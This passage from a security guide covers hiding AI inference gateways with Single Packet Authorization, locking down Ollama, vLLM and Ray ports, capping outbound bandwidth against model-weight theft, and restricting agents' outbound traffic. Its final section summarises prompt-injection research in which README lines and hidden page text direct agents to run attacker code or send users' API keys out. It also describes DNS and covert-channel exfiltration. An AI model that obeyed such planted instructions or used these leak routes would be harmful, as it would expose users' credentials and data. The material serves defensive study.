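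| Field | 2021 draft | Final 2022 text | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client ID | 32 bits, optional | 256 bits, assigned to each pair of user and device | Stops no attack alone, but lets the gateway use a separate key for each device and block a stolen one |
| Nonce | 16 random bits | Unchanged | Replay of a captured packet while it is still fresh |
| Timestamp | Valid for perhaps 15 to 30 seconds | Unchanged | Replay of a captured packet later |
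| Source address | The client's public IP address | Unchanged | Use of a captured packet from a different address |
| One-time password | Required | Required | Forgery by someone who has seen earlier passwords |
| Counter | 64 bits, optional | Removed | Replay at any time |
| HMAC | Covers all the fields above | Unchanged, with more choices of algorithm | Forgery, alteration and floods of invalid packets |

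Both versions also allow an optional message type and a short message, which a client can use to name the service it wants.

The HMAC, or hash-based message authentication code, is a value that the client computes from the packet's other fields and a secret key. The gateway repeats the calculation and drops the packet if the results differ. This takes very little computing power, so the gateway can discard a flood of forged packets before it does any heavier processing. Some implementations add public-key encryption, but Garbis and colleagues recommend running that slower step only after the HMAC check passes.

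The source address is inside the packet because an attacker can change the address in the outer header. The HMAC covers the inner copy, so the attacker cannot change it without the key. This does not protect against an eavesdropper on the same hotel Wi-Fi, whose traffic may leave from the same public address, so the nonce and the one-time password have to stop that person.

The HMAC does not encrypt the packet, so an eavesdropper can read the client ID and any message in it unless the implementation adds encryption.

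Version 2.0 added the nonce, timestamp and HMAC protections, according to Garbis (2022) in *CSA's Software-Defined Perimeter Specification, V2*.

### Repeated nonces and the missing counter

A 16-bit nonce has only 65,536 possible values, so a busy client will sometimes pick the same one twice. Suppose an agent runtime opens 50 connections in 30 seconds and the gateway rejects any nonce that it has already seen from that client ID in this window. The second packet avoids the first one's nonce with probability 65,535/65,536, the third avoids both earlier ones with probability 65,534/65,536, and so on. The chance of at least one collision is

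1 − (65,535/65,536 × 65,534/65,536 × … × 65,487/65,536) ≈ 1.9%.

At 300 connections in the same window, the chance is about even. A runtime that opened 50 connections every 30 seconds all day would send 144,000 packets. Each packet's nonce could collide with any of about 50 recent ones, so the gateway would wrongly reject about 110 packets a day. The client can try again with a new nonce, but the gateway sends no error message, so these failures would look like random network faults.

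The draft's counter avoids the problem because the client adds one to it for every packet, so two genuine packets from the same client never carry the same number. At a million packets a second, a 64-bit counter would last more than 500,000 years. The gateway accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. In practice, it should also accept a few recent numbers it hasn't yet seen, because packets sent close together can arrive in the wrong order.

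The counter creates a different risk, which the Alliance points out in the draft. If an attacker gets the gateway to accept a very large number, the gateway will then reject the real client's lower numbers. The attacker would need the client's key to do this, unless the gateway updates its record before checking the HMAC. Separate keys for each client and a limit on how far the counter can jump would contain the damage.

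The final text drops the counter field, but the one-time password normally still depends on a counter. The standard algorithm, RFC 4226, computes each password from a shared secret and a number that both sides increase after every use. If the packet does not carry that number, the gateway has to try the next few values until one matches. A gateway that tries ten values can no longer match a client's passwords after ten lost packets in a row, and the two must synchronise again.

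Implementers who follow the final text can still avoid false rejections if they don't rely on the nonce alone to identify repeated packets. The gateway can reject passwords it has already accepted, or remember the whole 256-bit HMAC of each recent packet. Two different packets are extremely unlikely to share an HMAC, even if their nonces match.

### UDP and TCP

An SPA packet can travel over UDP or TCP, the internet's two main transport protocols. UDP sends a packet without any prior exchange, while TCP first sets up a connection, which requires the receiver to reply.

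With UDP, the gateway can check the packet and send no reply if it is invalid, so a scanner cannot distinguish the port from one behind a firewall that drops all traffic. An invalid first packet from an unknown address is suspicious, so the gateway can log an attack as soon as it begins.

With TCP, the gateway must complete a connection with any caller before it can receive the SPA packet. Scanners can therefore see the port, and an attacker can use up the gateway's memory by opening many connections. The gateway still avoids the heavier computation of setting up TLS with unauthenticated callers. Some hotel and company networks block unfamiliar UDP traffic, so an operator may need TCP as a fallback, but enabling it makes the gateway visible to everyone.

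Even over UDP, an attacker who knows the gateway's address can send enough traffic to fill the gateway's internet connection. Garbis and colleagues warn that a public DNS name such as controller1.sdp.mycompany.com gives attackers a target. They suggest using private DNS or connecting directly by IP address instead.

### Clients that share a public address

When the gateway opens a port to 203.0.113.50, everyone in the hotel whose traffic leaves from that address can reach it. Another guest could find the port during those few seconds and connect to it. They would still need a valid certificate to complete mutual TLS, but they could try to exploit a flaw in the gateway's TLS software. The same problem arises in a cloud network where dozens of agents share one outbound address.

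The gateway can reduce this risk by opening the port for only a few seconds. A firewall that tracks connections can then close the port to new connections without dropping the engineer's existing one.

Shared addresses can also lock out legitimate users. The laptop has to find out its public address before it can include that address in the SPA packet. Some mobile networks use several public addresses, so the packet may leave from one and the connection from another. The gateway then opens the port to the wrong address. The same thing can happen if the laptop sends the packet over IPv4 and then connects over IPv6.

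### Lost packets and wrong clocks

A client that sends an SPA packet over UDP doesn't find out whether it arrived. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026) identifies this as a reliability problem, because the client can only keep trying to connect at arbitrary intervals. If the network loses 2% of packets, one in 50 first attempts will fail. Sending two packets reduces that to one in 2,500 if losses are independent, though they often come in bursts on poor Wi-Fi. The second packet needs a new nonce and password, or the gateway will treat it as a replay.

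Timing can cause failures too. The laptop's connection attempt may reach the gateway before the gateway has processed the SPA packet. The firewall then drops the attempt, and the laptop usually waits about a second before trying again. On a slow satellite link, the port may close before the connection attempt arrives.

A wrong clock has a more lasting effect. If the laptop's clock is two minutes slow and the gateway accepts timestamps up to 30 seconds old, the gateway will reject every packet and the engineer will get no reply, just as a stranger would. A lost packet, an expired key and a blocked device all look the same from the laptop, so support staff need access to the gateway's logs.

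### Distributing and storing the secrets

Each client needs a secret key before it can send its first SPA packet, but the specification leaves safe delivery of that key to implementers. Emailing the key as an attachment would expose it to anyone who could read the mailbox. A company can use its device management system to install keys on its own laptops. Getting a key onto a partner's laptop is harder, and the operator may need a one-time enrolment link that expires quickly and requires the partner's engineer to log in.

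Key storage is a second weak point. *Towards Zero-Trust 6GC* (2023) describes a test system for mobile networks in which the controller generates the SPA keys for all hosts and stores them in one MySQL database. Anyone who copied that database could produce valid SPA packets for every client, but would still fail at mutual TLS as long as the TLS private keys were stored elsewhere.

Following the specification's examples could weaken that separation. In the sample login reply, the controller sends the client new SPA keys and a new TLS key together. The controller then handles the secrets for both layers, so one break-in there could defeat both. It is safer for each device to generate its own TLS private key and never send it anywhere.

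The same sample shows SPA keys of only 64 bits, although the controller's message to the gateway uses 256-bit secrets. Anyone who captures a packet protected by a 64-bit key can test guesses without contacting the gateway, and a well-funded attacker could try every possible key. Implementers should use 256 bits throughout.

### A controller that is compromised or offline

An attacker who compromises the SDP controller can instruct every gateway to accept their device. The operator should therefore administer the controller from a separate network with phishing-resistant login, and send its logs to a system that the controller cannot alter.

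As with a compromised VPN appliance, a separate firewall behind the SDP gateway limits the damage. API keys or user tokens issued by a system other than the controller also limit it.

An offline controller causes the opposite problem, since legitimate users may be unable to connect. The 2021 draft allows implementations to let an already authenticated client go directly to the gateway while its access remains valid. In the final text, Garbis and colleagues note that some implementations need a controller online for every access, and they expect many operators to run several controllers in a cluster.

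If clients can connect while the controller is down, the gateway won't receive notice that someone has lost their access. If permissions last eight hours, an engineer dismissed just after the controller fails could keep using the model for most of a working day. That may be acceptable for an internal chat assistant. For access that would let someone copy the model's weights, the gateway should refuse connections when it cannot reach a controller.

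A failed controller cannot log its own failure, so the specification has clients log each attempt to reconnect, then an error when they give up and look for another controller. If they find none, they log a critical event. Clients need a way to send these logs to the monitoring system that doesn't depend on the failed controller.

### Architecture Guide v3 and the proposed successor to SPA

The Alliance also publishes an Architecture Guide, which covers how to deploy an SDP rather than the format of its messages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Software-Defined Perimeter* (2025) invited comments on version 3 of the guide until 5 December 2025. The Alliance has since finalized that version, which it dates 8 May 2026.

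Griffiths (2026) writes in *Deep Dive into the Software-Defined Perimeter (SDP) Guide v3* that the new guide treats SPA as one option among several. In one alternative, the protected service makes an outbound connection to an enforcement point, much like the connector of an identity-aware proxy. This avoids opening a port to everyone in a hotel, but clients must still reach the enforcement point, so the operator has to protect that instead. Griffiths works for NetFoundry, a vendor in this market, and has a commercial interest in the change.

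The guide also introduces the Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP), which the Alliance presents as a successor to SPA. A client sends an encrypted request, or "knock", to a separate NHP server. If the server approves it, the server instructs the gateway to open a port, then sends the client the address to use and the time allowed. This reply would fix the blind retries, though a client that fails still gets no reply. NHP's packet header also includes a 64-bit counter like the one in the 2021 draft.

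The Cloud Security Alliance also argues that NHP is much faster than SPA, but it bases part of this comparison on SPA implementations that use RSA, a slow form of public-key cryptography. The packet in the 2022 specification needs only an HMAC, so an operator whose product follows that design should not expect the same gain. The argument that NHP scales better is more convincing, because operators can add servers to check knocks without adding gateways.

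NHP's optional identity-based cryptography makes keys easier to distribute, but a central key generator can then obtain every client's private key. An attacker who took over that generator could impersonate any client. The protocol can use conventional certificates instead, which would be a better choice for protecting a valuable model.

NHP is still at an early stage. It has an Internet-Draft at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, but is not yet a standard. The text of the Alliance's publication gives the standard header as 160 bytes, while the field sizes in the table add up to 240. An 80-byte identity field accounts for the difference, and two teams that read the document differently could build programs that cannot communicate. For now, SPA over UDP or an established product with outbound-only connections is a safer choice for protecting a model.

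### Is hiding a service just obscurity?

Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", in which a system is safe only while attackers don't know how it works or where it is. They usually test a system by assuming that the attacker knows everything except the keys. An SDP can pass this test. An eavesdropper at the hotel can look up the public packet format and see that the laptop is communicating with 198.51.100.20, but neither helps them produce a valid HMAC.

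Port knocking, an older technique, is much weaker. The client tries a secret series of ports, and the server opens the real one if the order is right, but an eavesdropper who records the series can repeat it. An unpublished hostname also relies on obscurity, so it should only be an extra precaution.

SPA is useful even when mutual TLS rejects everyone without a certificate, because TLS software can have flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library that became public in 2014, let strangers read parts of a server's memory without presenting a certificate. SPA would have kept most of those strangers from reaching the vulnerable code.

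The benefit depends on SPA software being simpler and safer than what it protects. That is plausible, since it has to check only one short packet. But it processes input from the whole internet and can change firewall rules, so a flaw could be very serious. Operators need to update it as promptly as they would a VPN appliance.

Like other network controls, SPA cannot stop a client from misusing its legitimate access, and the Alliance acknowledges the same limit for NHP.

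### The hacking contests

The Cloud Security Alliance tested the idea publicly in February 2014 by inviting people around the world to break into a file server on a public cloud. The Alliance's *Software Defined Perimeter (SDP) Yet To Be Hacked* (2014) explains that contestants received the IP addresses of the server and of the SDP components in front of it, and could also study a reference system. The prize was a trip to two security conferences.

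Information Security Buzz reported that contestants sent more than 10 billion packets and that none of them got past SPA, the first of five security layers. Because the contestants knew the target's location and design, their failure is useful evidence on the obscurity objection.

A second contest began that September. After two weeks, the Cloud Security Alliance (2014) had counted 2.9 billion dropped packets and no successful SPA attempts. The alliance's *Software Defined Perimeter SDP Prevailing After Hackathon Kickoff* (2014) reports nearly 11 million attempts to break the first layer, about one for every 260 packets. Denial-of-service attacks were the most common type.

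The packet totals are therefore a poor measure of how hard skilled people tried, and they are also inconsistent. Security Buyer's *Cloud Security Alliance to Host Third Software Defined Perimeter (SDP) Hackathon* gives "more than 5 billion" for the first two contests together, half the figure reported for the first alone.

Nobody got past the first layer in either contest, so neither one tested the other four. The contestants started as outsiders without keys. They had not already stolen a laptop, copied the key database or taken over the controller, which are the more worrying cases for a model's owner. The prize was a conference trip, so an attacker who knew of a valuable flaw in the software would have had little reason to reveal it.

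The contests took place eight years before version 2.0 added the nonce, timestamp and HMAC to the packet, so they did not test the current format. The organisers also had an interest in the outcome. Junaid Islam, who co-chaired the Alliance's SDP group and described the first contest as "critical validation", was chief technology officer of Vidder, which sold access control products.

The third contest, in 2015, centered on stolen credentials, which is closer to the way many real break-ins start. The Cloud Security Alliance (2016) ran the fourth with Verizon and Vidder to examine the security and feasibility of a high-availability system on public clouds.

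The academic evidence is not very independent either. In the 2021 draft, the Alliance describes SDP as "proven" to secure company networks, cloud infrastructure and connected devices, and cites five papers. Ahmed Refaey, who contributed to the specification, is an author of all five. A more informative experiment would give an outside team a partner's working laptop, with valid keys and an open session, and measure what the team could reach besides the model's API.

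## Protecting model-serving endpoints

A VPN, a proxy or an SDP controls who can reach the AI gateway. The inference server behind the gateway needs its own rules, because developers usually write this software for private networks. Many inference servers don't require credentials by default, and they often accept administrative commands, such as deleting a model, on the same port as prompts. A model too large for one machine runs on several, which exchange data over internal ports that often accept connections from anyone who can reach them.

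### Ports and routes that must stay inside the segment

The path in a web request, called a route, selects the function the caller wants, as `/v1/chat/completions` does. One port can serve dozens of routes, so a firewall rule that opens the port exposes all of them.

Ollama's API on port 11434 accepts both management commands and prompts, and its documentation confirms that it requires no login. Even if the management routes are blocked, callers keep some administrative control because a request containing a prompt can also include settings. A caller can use `num_ctx` to change how much text the model can consider, which affects memory use, and `keep_alive` to override the server's setting for how long the model stays loaded afterwards. A gateway in front of Ollama should therefore remove both fields or replace them with fixed values.

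vLLM, which listens on port 8000 by default, does have an `--api-key` option, and an operator might reasonably expect it to cover the whole server. vLLM's *Security* page explains that it covers only routes beginning with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`. The route `/invocations`, which exists for compatibility with an Amazon service, answers prompts without any key. So do several others. Depending on the configuration, a caller without a key may also be able to stop the model with `/pause`, discard other people's requests with `/abort_requests` or change the model itself with `/update_weights`. A developer mode adds `/collective_rpc`, which can run arbitrary functions inside the engine, and the documentation says never to enable that mode in production.

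An API key can also grant too much access. Operators can let vLLM load adapters, small files that change how a model behaves, while it is running. The routes for doing so sit under `/v1`, so anyone with a key meant for sending prompts can then load adapters too.

Spreading a model over several machines opens more ports. By default, vLLM uses port 14579 to transfer the stored results of processing a prompt and port 29500 to coordinate copies of the model. It also relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that sends unencrypted messages between machines and accepts connections to its internal ports without checks. PyTorch can open one of these ports on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single machine, so that machine needs a firewall too. vLLM's optional gRPC interface, which other programs call through a separate port, also lacks authentication and encryption.

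Operators can easily overlook such a port. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in vLLM that made the main machine in every multi-machine deployment open a socket on all network interfaces. vLLM used the socket for only one way of splitting a model, so some operators had an exposed port that their deployments didn't use.

Ray is a framework for running programs across many machines, and vLLM can use it to coordinate them. Ray's *Security* page warns that anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard, job service or client service can run any code on the cluster. This is by design, since Ray is meant to run the code people send it, and its developers expect operators to isolate the cluster with controls outside Ray.

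Ray's configuration guide lists the default ports: 8265 for the dashboard and jobs, 10001 for clients, 6379 for central coordination, 52365 for an agent on each machine, and 10002 to 19999 for worker processes. Ray picks several other ports at random, so a narrow firewall rule for one of them may stop working at the next restart. The operator can fix those ports with start-up options, but it is simpler to allow all traffic among the cluster's machines and block everything else except the routes for users and administrators.

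| Software | What the gateway may forward | What must never leave the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | `/api/chat`, `/api/generate` or their OpenAI-style equivalents | Every other route on port 11434, especially those that create, copy, delete, download or upload models |
| vLLM | `/v1/chat/completions` and any other model route that the application uses | `/invocations`, `/pause`, `/update_weights` and all other routes on port 8000; the gRPC port; 14579, 29500 and PyTorch's other ports |
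| Ray | The port of the application that Ray runs | 6379, 8265, 10001, 10002–19999, 52365 and the random ports |

Ray has also supported access tokens since version 2.52. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns them on by default for local clusters, with some exceptions, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Every machine and client in a cluster shares one token, which does not expire and crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption. Ray's developers present tokens as an addition to network isolation, which seems right given these limitations.

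Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform combines several of these measures. A network policy confines traffic to the Ray cluster, mutual TLS authenticates the machines to one another, and the platform controls who can open the dashboard.

Even a service that listens only on 127.0.0.1 may be reachable from outside through the owner's browser. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes a flaw in Ray that let a malicious web page send commands to a developer's machine. The browser runs on that machine and can connect to its loopback address, so the commands never pass through a firewall at the edge of the network. Ray's maintainers fixed the flaw in November 2025, and CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited flaws in August 2026. Saglam, who works for Anyscale, the company behind Ray, points out that a token also defeats this kind of attack because the web page cannot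 read it.

### Placing the gateway and the administrators' route

In the running example, the inference server already has a private address, and the firewall allows only the AI gateway to reach the server's port 8000. If the model runs on several machines, those machines need their own network segment.

Machines running vLLM should not share a network segment with less trusted systems. vLLM's developers treat a whole Ray cluster as one trust domain, and in one common multi-machine set-up, vLLM copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to every worker. These often include passwords for cloud storage or private model libraries, which an intruder on any worker could read unless the operator has listed them as variables to withhold.

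The gateway should forward only requests to the routes that users need. In nginx, this takes one exact-match rule for each permitted route and a final rule that returns an error for everything else. Blocking a list of dangerous routes is less safe because new releases and plugins add routes that the list would miss.

Ollama's documentation includes a sample nginx configuration that accepts unencrypted traffic on port 80, forwards every route to port 11434 and adds no login. An operator who copied it unchanged could block outside access to port 11434 and still expose all the same functions on port 80.

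The gateway should also present its own key to vLLM. The key is weak protection for the reasons above, but if someone later widens the firewall rule by mistake, it still blocks the newly admitted machines from the main routes.

A permitted request can make the inference server open connections itself. Some models accept pictures, and vLLM will fetch a picture from an address in the prompt. A user could instead give an internal address, such as 169.254.169.254, where many cloud machines collect temporary credentials. The operator can restrict these downloads to named sites with `--allowed-media-domains`, and should also stop vLLM from following redirects, which can lead from a permitted site to a forbidden one. Blocking the server's outbound connections is a useful second barrier, but security groups on Amazon's cloud do not filter traffic to 169.254.169.254, so a firewall on the machine must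 block it.

Administrators need access that bypasses the gateway. The simplest option is SSH, an encrypted remote login, from a dedicated machine to port 22 on the inference server. The administrator can then call `/pause` or delete a model from the server itself, and port 8000 stays closed to everyone but the gateway. The `ray dashboard` command similarly carries the dashboard to the administrator's computer through an SSH tunnel. If a script has to update the weights regularly, a second small proxy can forward only the weight-update route and accept connections only from the script's machine.

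### Limits for each client

All of the inference server's traffic comes from the gateway, so the gateway has to stop one client from using up the capacity that the others need.

By default, Ollama processes one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 more. If each answer takes 20 seconds, a client that fills the queue creates nearly three hours of work (512 × 20 = 10,240 seconds), and other users get a "server overloaded" error. Limiting each client to two or three simultaneous requests prevents this, but limiting only requests per minute may not.

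Counting requests is also misleading because one request can generate many answers. In vLLM, the `n` parameter sets how many answers the model writes to the same prompt, and its default maximum is 16,384. A client limited to ten requests a minute could therefore request 163,840 answers a minute. vLLM's developers suggest a maximum of perhaps 64 or 128 for public services. With a maximum of 64, the same client could still request 640 answers a minute, so the gateway should also limit the tokens each client can use in an hour or a day.

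Clients who share a server can also learn about each other's prompts. vLLM saves its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the first token arrive sooner. An attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply. vLLM's developers cite research in which timing separated right guesses about the first eight tokens from wrong ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1.

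Firewall rules can't prevent this attack, because the attacker is a permitted client sending ordinary requests. The gateway can add a secret `cache_salt` value to every request, different for each customer, so that customers no longer share cached computation. The gateway should overwrite any value the client supplies. vLLM's developers do not consider this full isolation and recommend a separate vLLM instance for each customer who needs it.

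### Timeouts for long streamed answers

Most chat services stream answers, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. A gateway designed for ordinary web pages may cut the stream off. Operators can usually adjust how long the connection may stay idle and how long the whole answer may take.

The longest wait for data normally comes before the first token, so nginx's default timeout can be too short for long prompts. After the first token, a gap of more than a few seconds usually means something has gone wrong. Many proxies have only one idle timeout, which has to be long enough for the initial wait.

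The time limit for a complete answer should be based on the longest answer the gateway allows. A model that writes 40 tokens a second needs 500 seconds for a 20,000-token answer. A five-minute limit would cut it off after 12,000 tokens, and the user would probably try again, doubling the load.

The operator should also turn off response buffering, in which the proxy collects text before passing it on. When a user closes the browser, the gateway should close its connection to the inference server, because otherwise the model may keep generating the response.

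### The Ollama memory leak of 2026

The data security company Cyera found a flaw in Ollama (CVE-2026-7482) that shows why closing a port matters when no patch is available. Without a password, a caller could use a malformed model file to make Ollama copy unrelated contents of its memory into a new model, then send that model to a server of their choice. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), that memory might hold other users' prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and API keys.

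MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), dates the fix to 25 February, in Ollama 0.17.1, but the record appeared only on 4 May. The US government's NVD entry, *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, has the same publication date. For those 68 days, a scanner that relied on either source could not have flagged the vulnerable versions. According to NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, the release notes did not mark the fix as a security update, so even an owner who read them carefully could have decided to wait.

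An operator who had closed port 11434 to strangers was safe from them even before a fix arrived in February, and did not need to know about the flaw. This is the strongest practical argument for restricting network access to inference servers, which are new, change quickly and process complicated files.

The official record suggests three temporary measures. Configuring the server to listen only on a trusted address prevents outsiders from reaching it. A proxy that requires a login for management commands also stops people who can reach the server but aren't authorized to manage it. Limits on outbound traffic don't fix the flaw, but they stop the server from sending the stolen memory to the attacker.

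Closing the port gave much less protection to a company whose whole office could reach the server, because any employee, or any intruder on an employee's laptop, could have used the flaw against everyone else's conversations. A gateway that forwarded only prompts would have blocked the attack, but Ollama's sample proxy would have let it through.

It is hard to know how much harm the flaw did. On 4 May, CISA noted no exploitation, but NewMaxx reports that the attack did not crash the server or leave errors in its logs, so many victims would not have noticed. Cyera advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to assume that secrets in its memory have leaked and to replace them. NewMaxx also argues for restricting network access before updating, because the update leaves the management commands open to anyone who can connect.

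Inbound restrictions would not have helped with two other flaws that NewMaxx describes in Ollama's Windows updater. The updater fetches new versions over an outbound connection, and an attacker who could tamper with the reply could install their own software. On 10 May, neither flaw had a published fix, and the practical defence was to turn off automatic updates.

### The Mythos Preview case

In April 2026, Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

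Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Davies, in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*. Its spokesperson said the company had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that there was activity outside the vendor's environment. The company did not confirm who the users were, how they got in or how long they stayed. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the results of the investigation.

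*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) retells the more specific account, which also comes from Bloomberg. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly combined that person's access with a guess about the model's location, based on details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. They used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

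If this account is correct, the model's protection relied partly on keeping its location secret, and that secrecy failed as security engineers would expect. An SDP would have stopped a stranger who guessed the address, because they would have had no key. It would have done less against the contractor, who presumably had a working account and perhaps an approved device.

An allowlist of the vendor's addresses would have helped only if the group connected from elsewhere, such as their own homes. If they worked inside the vendor's environment, as Anthropic's statement suggests, their traffic would have come from a permitted address. Mutual TLS with a certificate tied to the contractor's laptop would have made it harder for the contractor to pass the access on to friends, but the contractor could still have relayed the friends' prompts.

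Authorising each person for each model would probably have been the most useful control. The gateway would then refuse a contractor whose work did not involve Mythos, even if they knew where it was. Whether Anthropic or the vendor had such a check is not public. A separate deployment for each vendor, open only to named staff, would also limit what a careless user's account could reach.

Limits and logs for each account might have shortened the episode. An account shared by several people tends to be used at odd hours, from unfamiliar addresses and for prompts unrelated to the job. If a vendor sends all its employees' requests to the model under one shared key, the model's owner can't see these signs, so the contract should require the vendor to identify which employee made each request.

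David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was close to inevitable. Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to the model, but Lindner estimated that thousands of people at those companies could use it. An operator who restricts a model to a few organisations should count the people who can use it, because any of them can share their access.

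### Limiting outbound bandwidth to protect the weights

The reports about Mythos describe people using the model, and nothing in them suggests that anyone copied its weights. Theft of the weights is worse for the owner, because a thief can run the copy anywhere, without the gateway's limits or logs. The weights of a large model take up far more data than the text it produces, so an operator can slow theft by capping how fast data may leave the segment that holds them.

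Anthropic has used such caps since May 2025, when it announced them with its Claude Opus 4 model. It called them preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits over time, until it would be very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before someone noticed. The announcement did not give the rate.

A worked example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a service produces a million tokens a second at its busiest, and each token takes 4 bytes as plain text. Its answers then amount to 4 megabytes a second (MB/s). If the operator caps outbound traffic at exactly that rate, one terabyte of weights needs

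1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 4,000,000 bytes per second = 250,000 seconds ≈ 69 hours.

This is just under three days. A theft that began at six on a Friday evening would be about 90% complete at nine on Monday morning. The cap therefore gives defenders time to detect a theft but does not prevent it, and it helps little if nobody responds to alarms at weekends.

The thief would also have to use the whole allowance, leaving no room for customers' answers, and someone would probably notice quickly. A patient thief could use a tenth of the allowance and finish in 29 days. An alarm on the total sent to each destination over a week or a month is better at catching this than an alarm on transfer speed.

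The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, a thief might compress the weights first. If the terabyte stores each weight in 16 bits, reducing that to 4 bits would cut the size to a quarter and the transfer time to about 17 hours, with some loss of quality.

Formatting matters even more, because streaming services often add a couple of hundred bytes of it to each token. At 200 bytes a token, the same million tokens a second take up 200 MB/s, and a cap at that rate would let the terabyte out in 83 minutes. Operators should therefore send answers across the capped boundary in a compact form and add the formatting on the other side.

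A cap on outbound traffic protects small deployments more because their normal traffic is much lower. A company server that produces 1,000 tokens a second needs about 4 kilobytes a second to send them as plain text. At that rate, copying out a 60-gigabyte model would take 174 days.

The cap has to cover the whole segment, including the model store. If 100 servers each have their own 4 MB/s cap, a thief who controls all of them can send 400 MB/s by splitting the file among them. The device that enforces the cap should be separate from the servers, since an intruder with administrator rights on a server could remove a limit enforced there. Exceptions for backups, logs and the delivery of weights to another data centre also need review, because any of them may allow far more traffic than the cap. When the operator has a legitimate need to transfer the weights, it can open a separate path to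 one fixed destination for the duration of the transfer and require two people to approve it.

A thief who controls an inference server could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to a client they control. A firewall cannot recognise these pieces, but they still count towards the cap on outbound data. The cap does not stop someone from carrying out a disk containing the weights, or a customer from collecting a model's answers to train a competing model.

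## Limiting what agents can reach

Operators need to control which destinations their agents can reach, because agents often hold API keys, customer records and internal documents. A bandwidth cap can slow the theft of a terabyte of model weights, but it won't stop the theft of an API key, which fits in a single web request.

### Why agents need stricter outbound rules than servers

An ordinary server connects to the destinations in its code and settings, which a reviewer can read in advance. An agent picks its destinations as it works, and text from strangers can influence the choice. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant whose user asks it to find and set up a popular Python project. The project's README file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program from an attacker's site. If the model treats this line as an instruction,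 the agent runs the program. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Text from a hostile page can reach the model even if the user never chose to open the page, because many assistants automatically fetch a link's title and description to show a preview. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in page titles, descriptions, body text and links. The instructions told the agent to verify its connection by sending the user's API key to an outside address, while the user asked only for a summary of the page. In 423 of 480 runs with a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the agent contacted the attacker's server. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless.

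The tests favoured the attacker, because the key was visible in the model's context and the system prompt explained little beyond how to call tools. Commercial products may resist attacks better. Lan and colleagues argue that more capable models could do worse because they follow instructions more reliably, but did not test any.

An operator should assume that an agent may send any information it has to any destination it can reach. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026), a proposed design for running agents on Kubernetes, builds on an observation by the programmer Simon Willison. It argues that serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them limits the damage. Outside communication is often the easiest to remove, because the agent's whole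 purpose tends to be reading documents and working with private data.

### Setting up the rules

The operator first blocks all outbound traffic from the agent's machine or container, including traffic from programs the agent launches. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that only some agents have even basic network filtering, and argues for applying the same controls to browsing, APIs, messaging, email and shell commands. A filter on the browsing tool achieves little if the agent can fetch the same page from a command line.

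A proxy setting alone does not enforce the block, because a child process can ignore it and open its own connection (Gopalakrishna, 2026, *Connection Escrow*). A firewall also has to drop all traffic that does not go through the proxy. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran the proxy under the administrator's account and applied the firewall rule to the agent's unprivileged account, so the agent could neither change the proxy nor go around it.

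Model calls should go through the AI gateway, which adds the provider's API key and replaces any key that the agent supplies. A model provider's public address usually serves all its customers, so if the agent can reach that address directly, injected text could give it an attacker's key. The agent's prompts would then go to the attacker's account.

Next, the operator lists destinations by name for each task. *Environment Steering* (2026) explains when such a list is sufficient. If the user asks the agent to send a report to a named colleague, a rule that allows only that recipient keeps the report from an attacker, whatever the message contains. The email tool has to enforce this rule, because a firewall can identify only the mail server, not the recipient. The operator cannot list the destination in advance if the agent must read it from a document, such as the account number on a bill.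 In that case, the tool can require that the number come from a source the user pointed to.

A task's needs may also change as it proceeds. The sandbox in *CodeAlchemy* (2026) could reach package registries, the public libraries from which programmers download software components, only during setup. It then stopped every setup process and removed all network access. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model in sandboxes, describes a system that can change the network rules while a sandbox is running. The system closes every connection opened under the old rules before the new ones take effect, because the agent could otherwise use a tunnel left open from setup.

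DNS lookups need their own restriction. An agent can leak the password `hunter2` by looking up `hunter2.attacker.example`. The company's own DNS server forwards the query to the attacker's DNS server, which records it, so the agent never has to connect to the attacker directly. Forcing all lookups through the company's server is therefore not enough. That server, or a filter in front of it, must also refuse names that are not on the allowlist.

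The proxy should also reject internal addresses, especially 169.254.169.254, the metadata address that serves cloud credentials. It has to check the address after resolving the name, because whoever controls a domain can point it at an internal machine. Attackers commonly return a harmless address for the check, then an internal one for the connection. The defence in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) is to resolve the name once, reject private and metadata addresses, and connect only to the address that passed.

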